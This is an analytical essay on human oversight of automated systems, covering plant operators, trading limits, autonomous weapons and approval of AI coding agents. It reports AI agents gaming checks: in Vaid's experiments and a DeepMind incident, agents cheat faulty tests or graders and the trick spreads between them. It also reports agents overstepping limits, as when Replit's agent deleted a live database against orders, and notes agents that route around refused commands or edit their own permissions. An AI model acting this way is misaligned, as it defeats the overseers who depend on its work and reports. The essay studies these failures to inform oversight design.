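An operator with 20 seconds to intervene is on the loop by the usual definition but will fail more than nine times in ten. Training that halved the median response time would raise the chance of success to only 31%. Five minutes' notice of each action would raise it to 98% without any training. Where the task can tolerate a delay, slowing the machine down is usually a better use of resources than training the operator.

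These figures assume that the operator is always watching. If the operator watches the screen only half the time and notices nothing the rest of the time, the 98% falls to 49%.

When harm accumulates, as it did for Knight Capital, a trading firm that a faulty program nearly ruined in 2012, even a late stop prevents further losses. If a program loses $10,000 a second, the median response of 60 seconds costs $600,000, but one response in twenty takes longer than 224 seconds and costs over $2.2 million. A firm that plans around the median will be unprepared for the losses most likely to put it out of business.

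### What a chemical plant expects of its operators

Process industries, such as chemicals and fuel storage, already use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much to rely on a person. LOPA estimates how often a particular accident will occur. The analyst starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as an operator opening the wrong valve, then multiplies it by the probabilities that each layer of protection fails when needed. The calculation may also include other factors, such as the chance that a leak ignites.

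*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group issued in 2009, gives the example of a weekly task that someone gets wrong 1% of the time, or 0.52 times a year. If an alarm and the operator's response to it together fail one time in ten, an accident should happen about once in 19 years. A second, independent layer of protection that fails equally often would reduce that to about once in 190 years. The company compares the accident rate with a target and adds protection if the rate is too high.

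The group wrote its guidance after an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005. A gasoline tank there overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapor ignited, according to *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011). The guidance requires a layer to be effective, independent of the other layers and of the initiating event, and open to audit. An alarm counts as a layer only together with the sensor, the person who hears the alarm and the valve that person closes, and the layer fails if any of these parts fails.

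When an alarm runs through a plant's ordinary control system, the analyst may assume that the alarm and the operator together reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most. If a company wants to claim more, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, classes the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a factor of 100.

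The rules on time are just as strict. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a conference paper by process-safety consultants, starts from the moment when it becomes too late to prevent the accident. Engineers calculate that moment from the physics of the process, not from how fast they hope people will be. Detection, decision and response must all be finished before then. The analyst allows five minutes for the decision when the signal is clear and the process simple, and ten when the operator has to work out the cause.

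The ten-minute figure comes from older estimates for nuclear control rooms, in which operators had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes available and 99% with forty. When the whole response must take less than 15 minutes, Bridges and his co-authors no longer accept expert judgment alone as evidence that it will work. If nobody has seen the fault before, the operator's response doesn't count as a safeguard, however much time there is.

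A person with 20 seconds to stop a weapon or a trading program would get no credit under these rules. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a plant operator often has to diagnose a fault, while a well-drilled air-defense crew may need to make only one familiar decision. The exclusion of new faults is harder to dismiss, because people are often kept in the loop to deal with the unexpected, and LOPA gives no credit for that. People sometimes improvise brilliantly, but nobody can predict how often they will.

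Plants can test their assumptions with drills. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills covering twelve alarms at three companies. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and every operator succeeded. But a supervisor began each drill by handing the operator a card, so the drills did not test whether anyone would notice the alarm. Each alarm was also drilled only five to twelve times, and operators who failed one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59% of the time.

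Companies often claim more than such evidence supports. Chambers and Pearson report that after Buncefield, some fuel depots submitted analyses to regulators that put the chance of human error at one in a thousand. The regulator's specialists considered this very low and in need of strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's figures came from, only that it had always used them. If the true chance of error is one in ten, a figure of one in a thousand makes an accident look a hundred times less likely than it is.

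### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several safeguards at once, as when a power cut silences two alarms.

Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and that 20% of each one's failures come from a cause they share. Both then fail from the shared cause 2% of the time. Each also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time, and these separate failures coincide in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of cases. The total is about 2.6%, more than two and a half times the 1% expected if the safeguards were independent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 2.05%, and adding more would never bring it below 2%.

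Chambers and Pearson also found this problem in the fuel depots' analyses. Two alarms may have separate sensors but rely on the same valve, so if the valve sticks, neither alarm helps. The shared part is often a person. According to the 2009 guidance, the simplest approach is to assume that an operator whose mistake started the trouble will not respond correctly to the alarm either. Whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a bad instruction, may still be present.

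Having a second person check the work helps less than one would expect. One question in the guidance is what would allow a checker to see an error that the first person missed. If the first operator opens the wrong valve and then tells the checker which valve to inspect, the checker will confirm only that this valve is open. If the first operator forgets the job, the checker may never be called. People may also take less care when they know somebody will check their work.

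The same question applies when a person approves an AI agent's work by reading the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out the step that deleted a database, the reviewer is no more likely to discover the deletion than the operator's colleague is to find the right valve. Checking the database itself takes longer but is a much more independent safeguard.

Combining people and machines can work very well when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, based on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were the most accurate because their members' errors differed and tended to cancel out. Automation bias could reduce that benefit if the doctor sees the AI's answer first.

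### Whether the person improves on the machine

A reviewer can overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones, so an approval step can make a system less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

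On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when they approve or reject an action.

Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on who was better at the task alone. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people helped by the AI with 69%. Over a thousand reviews, adding the person would increase the number of mistakes from 270 to 310. When the same researchers ran the experiment with photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

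Wilson and colleagues reasonably use these results to argue against the idea that a person in the loop makes a system safe. But their further suggestion, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, doesn't follow. When the AI was the stronger partner, the combination performed worse than the AI alone, but people also gained more from its help than from the help of a weaker AI. A better model can therefore make the pair more accurate, even if the person then makes the results worse than the model's would be alone.

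*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. That suggested that the problem might be fading, but newer evidence is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35.

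Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis bear on that second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the human authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Some experiments had contrary results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and as models improve, the person will be the stronger partner on fewer tasks.

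Dividing the work between a person and AI may be more promising than having the person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when they divided the task this way. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

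These results don't settle whether a reviewer prevents catastrophes, because both meta-analyses pool measures of average performance, such as accuracy, quality or speed. A reviewer who introduced forty small mistakes and prevented one disaster would look harmful by that measure but be well worth having. The rare-target experiments are a reason to doubt that many reviewers are like this, since they would hardly ever see a potential disaster.

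### Errors that spread

The formula for the approval step also assumes that one error does not affect the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested AI agents that could see one another's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code would fail that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

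Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each of which an automatic check had accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, and a reviewer catches 60% of cheats. The formula predicts that about three cheats will get through. The reviewer has only about a 3% chance (0.6 to the seventh power) of catching all seven expected cheats, so at least one will almost certainly enter the record as accepted work. If the agents then behave as Vaid's did, the reviewer will face about 94 cheats in the next round and miss about 38.

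A stricter reviewer helps but doesn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats later cheated too. The rejected code was still in the record, where the agents could see a method that worked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Timing also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. Adding a line to the record to say that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying only modestly, from 96% to 68%.

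Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

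Cheating doesn't always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on a second problem. The experiments all involved the same kind of programming task. Most used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. In a chemical plant, 27 minutes is plenty of time to respond to a clear alarm, but here the grader was accepting the answers,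 so anyone watching the total would have seen progress at about twice the earlier rate.

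## Limits set before the system starts

A limit fixed in advance can stop an error that nobody has noticed. If an automated trading program may hold at most $100,000 worth of shares, a fault can't make it buy $10 million worth while everyone is asleep. The label "out of the loop" applies to any program that runs unattended, with or without such a cap, though one without a cap is much more likely to ruin its owner.

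Whoever sets a limit has to choose what it restricts, where the threshold lies, how the machine checks it and what happens when the machine reaches it. The limit fails if the threshold is too loose or if the person or program it is meant to restrain can easily override it. It also fails if it restricts the wrong quantity. For example, a program that never holds more than $100,000 of shares can still buy and sell them thousands of times a day and lose a little each time.

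### What an order has to pass

US brokers must put automatic checks between trading programs and the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed this requirement through Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

Suppose a program wants to buy 5,000 shares at $52 when the last trade was at $50. The broker's system rejects any order priced more than 5% away from the last trade, any order worth over $500,000, and any order that would take the customer's total exposure above $2 million. This order is 4% above the last price and worth $260,000, so it passes the first two checks. But the customer's exposure is already $1.8 million, and the order would bring it to $2.06 million, so the system rejects it.

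The price check catches a misplaced decimal point, and the size check catches extra zeros. Only the limit on the total catches a program that keeps sending orders of an ordinary size. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires all three, along with a check for duplicate orders. The limit on the total applies to each customer and to the broker as a whole. The broker chooses the thresholds but must keep the financial checks under its direct and exclusive control, so customers can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule was already in force in 2012, but it did not prevent Knight Capital's program from running out of control that year.

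The European Union has similar requirements in RTS 6, its technical standards for algorithmic trading. Article 15 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on how many messages a firm sends to the exchange. It also requires the system to switch off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Firms must also count every order toward the limits as soon as they send it. If the running total lagged by even a second, a program sending a thousand orders a second could go far past the limit before any check detected it.

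RTS 6 leaves the thresholds to the firm too. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in a February 2026 briefing that trading, risk management and compliance staff should set them together. Traders know best what a normal order looks like, but they lose business when the system rejects one, which is a good reason not to let them set the thresholds alone.

### Citigroup's mistyped basket

Citigroup had many such limits in London on May 2, 2022, when a trader's error made European share prices fall sharply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined its London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened.

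The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's deal. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket became 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but the field he or she used depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, and the system had put in a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, that gave −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see when selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

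A pop-up window then listed 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One of the soft blocks was for the total value of the basket, but instead of a figure it showed the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Missing data had therefore caused both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up to fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

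A final window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The trader, who had now clicked to proceed three times, was in the loop by any definition.

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and markets closed for the holiday | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
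| Nothing, until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in almost 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader intended. By the end, one broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million. The damage might have been far greater, but the trader had picked an algorithm that spreads sales over the day to get a good price, and the slower pace also left more time to stop the sales.

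One monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader discovered the mistake by noticing that the desk's overall position looked wrong.

The hard blocks removed 56% of the basket without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong, while the soft blocks removed none of it. Soft blocks are warnings, which work as an approval step and depend on a person who has just made a mistake and doesn't know it.

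But the hard blocks were badly chosen. One capped each order at $2 billion, although the average order in the intended basket was worth about $166,000. Even in the mistaken basket, the average order was worth $1.3 billion, which was under the cap. Because the cap did not limit the basket's total value, a basket of 349 orders, each just below $2 billion, could come to nearly $700 billion without breaching it.

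A hard block on the basket's total would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion, but the bank did not extend it to London until eleven days after the error. Even that limit is loose for a $58 million trade. A basket 60 times too large would still pass, at about $3.5 billion, which is more than twice what the bank actually sold.

ESMA's 2026 guidance rules out several of these weaknesses. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Firms must apply their limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm cuts it into, and traders must not be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. That would probably help only if they had to type the right detail.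 Someone who types 58 million into the wrong field may well do it again, whereas few people would type "196 billion" without stopping to think.

### Bounds on a weapon

Limits set in advance matter even more for a weapon that nobody can call back. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something matching a "target profile", such as the radar or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The person who launches it doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when or where it will strike, so most of that person's control has to come before launch.

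In May 2021 the ICRC urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. For the rest it proposed limits on:

- the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- how long the weapon operates, over how wide an area and on what scale;
- the situation, for example only where there are no civilians.

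It also called for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Only this last requirement concerns whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The ICRC was still calling for the same limits in March 2026 (ICRC, 2026).

Many armed forces already keep within such limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that they generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and many of the weapons are fixed in place.

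Landmines are the exception. A mine has about the tightest possible limit on area because it doesn't move, but a pressure plate can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and many mines stay active for years. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and describes the humanitarian consequences of their use as unacceptable. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.

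The weapons it does cover must keep to an intended time and area. A weapon can check the time with a clock and its position with satellite navigation, although an enemy may jam or falsify the navigation signal. Target type is harder to check because the target profile only approximates what the commander cares about. A vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender may look the same to a heat sensor as one that is about to fire. The weapon may also be unable to check for civilians, in which case that limit depends entirely on the commander's judgment at launch.

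The main objection to relying on advance limits is that the battlefield changes after launch. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a website for military professionals, argues that earlier human input can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use. It suggests that some weapons may have to work at human speed.

Limits on time and area partly answer the objection, because they restrict how out of date the commander's judgment can become. Suppose civilians enter an empty area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that someone has arrived is under 2% after ten minutes, about 10% after an hour and 45% after six hours. Doubling the area might roughly double the rate of arrivals. A missile that searches a small patch of sea for ten minutes is therefore very different from a drone that circles over a town all afternoon, though in both cases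 the human may be out of the loop after launch.

This calculation treats change as random, but an enemy who learns the target profile can deliberately disguise vehicles or set out decoys. The ICRC argues that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The Department of Defense requires testing against adversaries who adapt. It also requires a new senior review if the targets, the environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those it approved. These rules are sensible, but they work between missions and can't help with a weapon that is already in the air.

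These limits also depend on thorough testing. A limit on target type is of little use if nobody has tested how often the weapon mistakes one target for another. When the White House ordered a quick update of the directive in June 2026, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or got weapons into the field faster.

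### Permissions for an AI agent

An AI agent acts through other software, such as a file system, a database or a payment service, and that software can reject its requests. The person who deploys the agent decides what it may do by choosing which accounts and access keys to give it.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment: the agent works in a sealed-off part of a computer, often on copies of files | The operating system, or software that simulates a separate machine | Anything the agent can still reach over a network |
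| Read-only credential: a key that lets the agent look at data but not change it | The database or service that checks the key | Copying private data and sending it elsewhere |
| Spending cap | The bank or cloud provider | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting files |
| Separation from live systems: the agent works on a test version | Accounts with no access to the live version | Faults that a person later copies into the live version |

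Telling an agent not to delete anything is not a limit in this sense, because nothing prevents the deletion if the agent ignores or misunderstands the instruction. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent wiped a customer's live database despite orders to change nothing. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments also cheated after being told not to. Instructions probably make bad behavior less common, but an agent with only a read-only credential cannot change the data unless the database has a flaw or the agent obtains a credential that allows changes.

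Programmers often leave access keys in files, and an agent that can read those files can use the keys. An agent may also be able to edit the settings file that lists its own permissions. In either case, the limit becomes closer to a soft block. The safest arrangement is for a separate system to enforce the limit, using settings the agent can't access, much as US brokers must prevent customers from controlling the brokers' checks.

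Agents' limits can also apply to the wrong quantity. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and gets stuck repeating a $100 order 40 times an hour. Over a 60-hour weekend it would spend $240,000 without breaking its limit. A $500 cap on total spending would stop it after five orders.

Permissions also affect how far an error spreads between agents. In an incident that became public in 2026, Google DeepMind agents learned to fool their grader, and all of them could read the same library. If they could have read only entries that a person or an independent program had checked, the trick might not have spread beyond the agent that found it. The check would have had to be better than the grader, which accepted the false answers.

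### What tight limits cost

That restriction might have slowed the honest work too, because the agents couldn't have shared their methods freely. An agent with read-only access to a database can diagnose a fault but can't repair it. If an agent handles 200 tasks a week, its limits stop it on one in ten, and a person needs 15 minutes to finish each of those, the limits add five hours of human work a week.

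Tight limits on a weapon can make it miss its target. A vehicle moving at up to 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was last seen 15 minutes ago. A weapon restricted to a radius of 5 kilometers around that spot would cover only a quarter of that area.

Stopping an action can even cause damage. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff saw one rejection, split the purchase in two and got orders for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase drove the price up, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The limit worked as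 designed on each order but did not account for the two orders being meant to cancel out.

Limits tend to loosen, because a tight one gets in people's way every day and a loose one causes no trouble until something goes badly wrong. Citigroup's trading system used to suspend sales of a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised this to 15%, which was reasonable if ordinary orders kept getting stuck. But nobody reviewed the figure for more than two years. On the day of the mistyped basket, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. The bank went back to 5% four days later.

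Regulators try to prevent this by making exceptions temporary. Under RTS 6, a firm can still send an order that its limits have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances. The exception applies only to that specific trade and leaves the limit unchanged. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it.

Similarly, an AI agent might spend up to $20 freely but have to ask a person before spending more. If it asks twice a week, the person has time to look at each request properly, but if the threshold is so low that it asks forty times a day, the person may soon treat the requests as the Citigroup trader treated the 711 alerts.

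## Approving and interrupting AI agents

People who write software with AI agents may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. The agents' logs record every answer, so coding is the best place to see how people handle approval steps. Software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

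### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date. The agent first requests to read some files, and the program that runs it checks the request against a list of rules. Reading a file changes nothing, so the rules normally allow it without a person's approval.

The agent then proposes to change a line of code, and this time the rules require approval. The agent waits while the developer compares the old and new versions of the line. The developer can allow this edit, allow all edits for the rest of the session, or refuse. The rest of the session might go like this:

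| Minute | What happens | Where the developer is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads the invoice files without asking | On the loop, if watching |
| 1 | The agent asks to edit a file and waits | In the loop |
| 2 | The developer allows all edits, and four more go through | On the loop |
| 3 | The agent asks to run the tests, which are a Python program, and the developer clicks "don't ask again" for Python | In the loop |
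| 4 | The developer goes for coffee, and the agent writes and runs a new Python program | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The agent can't tell which date format the customer wants, and stops to ask | In the loop |

The developer has been in, on and out of the loop within ten minutes, using one product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that autonomy can vary substantially within a single product. If a company sold this agent as having a "human in the loop", that description would be accurate only for minutes one, three and nine.

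Minute three is probably the riskiest moment, because the developer thinks the request is about running tests, but the new rule covers any Python program, including one the agent writes a minute later to delete files. Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to letting the agent run any command.

Refusing a request also has limits, because it blocks only one command and the agent will normally look for another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes a user who refused several requests and watched the agent carry on with a different approach. The user couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the boundary the refusals were meant to set.

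Even someone who reads every request may not learn what it will do, because the prompt usually shows the command rather than its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine even when the script is harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide (a few reports had both problems). Because the reports cover only cases of harm, they don't show how often approval works.

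*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool deployed the project but also replaced a source code file with a comment. In another example, a database update also deleted three tables. Both commands matched what the user had asked for, so a careful reader would probably have approved them. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and reporting what changed. The typical report was under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 kilobytes for the raw record. An AI model did the approving in these tests, but a person could also read a report that short.

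When an approval prompt shows only one command, the user can also miss that the command completes a harmful series of steps. Copying a customer list into a folder is harmless, and so is making an empty folder public, but doing both publishes the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes prompts that link each request to the earlier steps it builds on.

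Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer see most of these requests. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14, new sessions on several of its paid plans would let an automated check decide which actions go ahead, unless the user had chosen otherwise. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The agent's attempted actions can therefore move a user from on the loop to in the loop without the user changing a setting.

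### How people use the controls

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. It included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes.

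Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from looser rules, but the figures suggest that many people stop approving each step when they can. People who trust the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which could explain some of the change.

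Users who still see permission requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of approved prompts at 93%, and the company's August announcement put it at 97%. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

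People reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, thirteen times the rate for single permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge because they describe the work in the terms the developer has been thinking in.

Developers who use other agents also do most of their correcting after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in nearly 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical. An AI model classified the pushback, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

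Interviews help explain why interruptions are rare. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into oversight before the agent started, by writing instructions, listing forbidden actions and agreeing on a plan. They put even more into checking the result. But they rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted.

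They had a sensible reason, since they had usually broken the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. When they noticed a problem midway, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. Some also found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

This makes Anthropic's interpretation of the interruptions less certain. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be monitoring closely, or may be doing something else and interrupt only after noticing that the agent is still running. Experienced users also let the agent run unattended more often, which gives them more occasions to interrupt it. The interviews took place a year before the latest usage figures and involved fairly small tasks, so developers may now watch long-running agents more carefully, but the logs don't show how closely users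 watch.

### What a log leaves out

A log records that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether that person thought about it, and the approval rate doesn't show this either. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, one is dangerous and 29 are harmless but unwanted. A perfect reviewer refuses all 30 and approves 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but has a 97% chance of approving the dangerous one.

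*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. This is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to the next one. Response times can reveal some of it, because nobody can read a fifty-line script in one second. But a slow approval doesn't show that the user read the script, since they may have been doing something else.

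The share of an agent's work that users keep also doesn't show how carefully they checked it. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 56% in sessions where the user and agent shared the writing. They point out that the agent's work may have been better in the first group of sessions, or users may have checked it less.

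*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It asks for evidence that the human approval step works, such as how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, while blocking the planted actions from taking effect.

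Anthropic ran a test like this before changing Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, they would have let through almost nine of ten errors, compared with four of ten for the reviewer in the earlier illustration of an approval step, who caught 60%.

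The share of participants who caught the command also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may reflect a change in who was being tested, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers are probably more careful with a live customer database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers did. This seems plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

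Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

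Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the longer people supervise agents, the less able they become to do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They think this problem is more fundamental than tired users clicking "yes".

One argument is that users stop reading closely because an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and keeps asking for approval. The agent also does work that users used to do, so experienced users get out of practice and beginners may never learn it. But users need that knowledge to recognize a bad plan or take over when the agent fails. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

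Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favor agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make it even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. Research on automation supports the claim about attention, and Anthropic's results with planted commands fit it well. The claim about skill draws on studies of other automated systems and of people using AI for other tasks. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They may only have been doing less of the work at the time, and the finding doesn't show that they later became worse at judging an essay.

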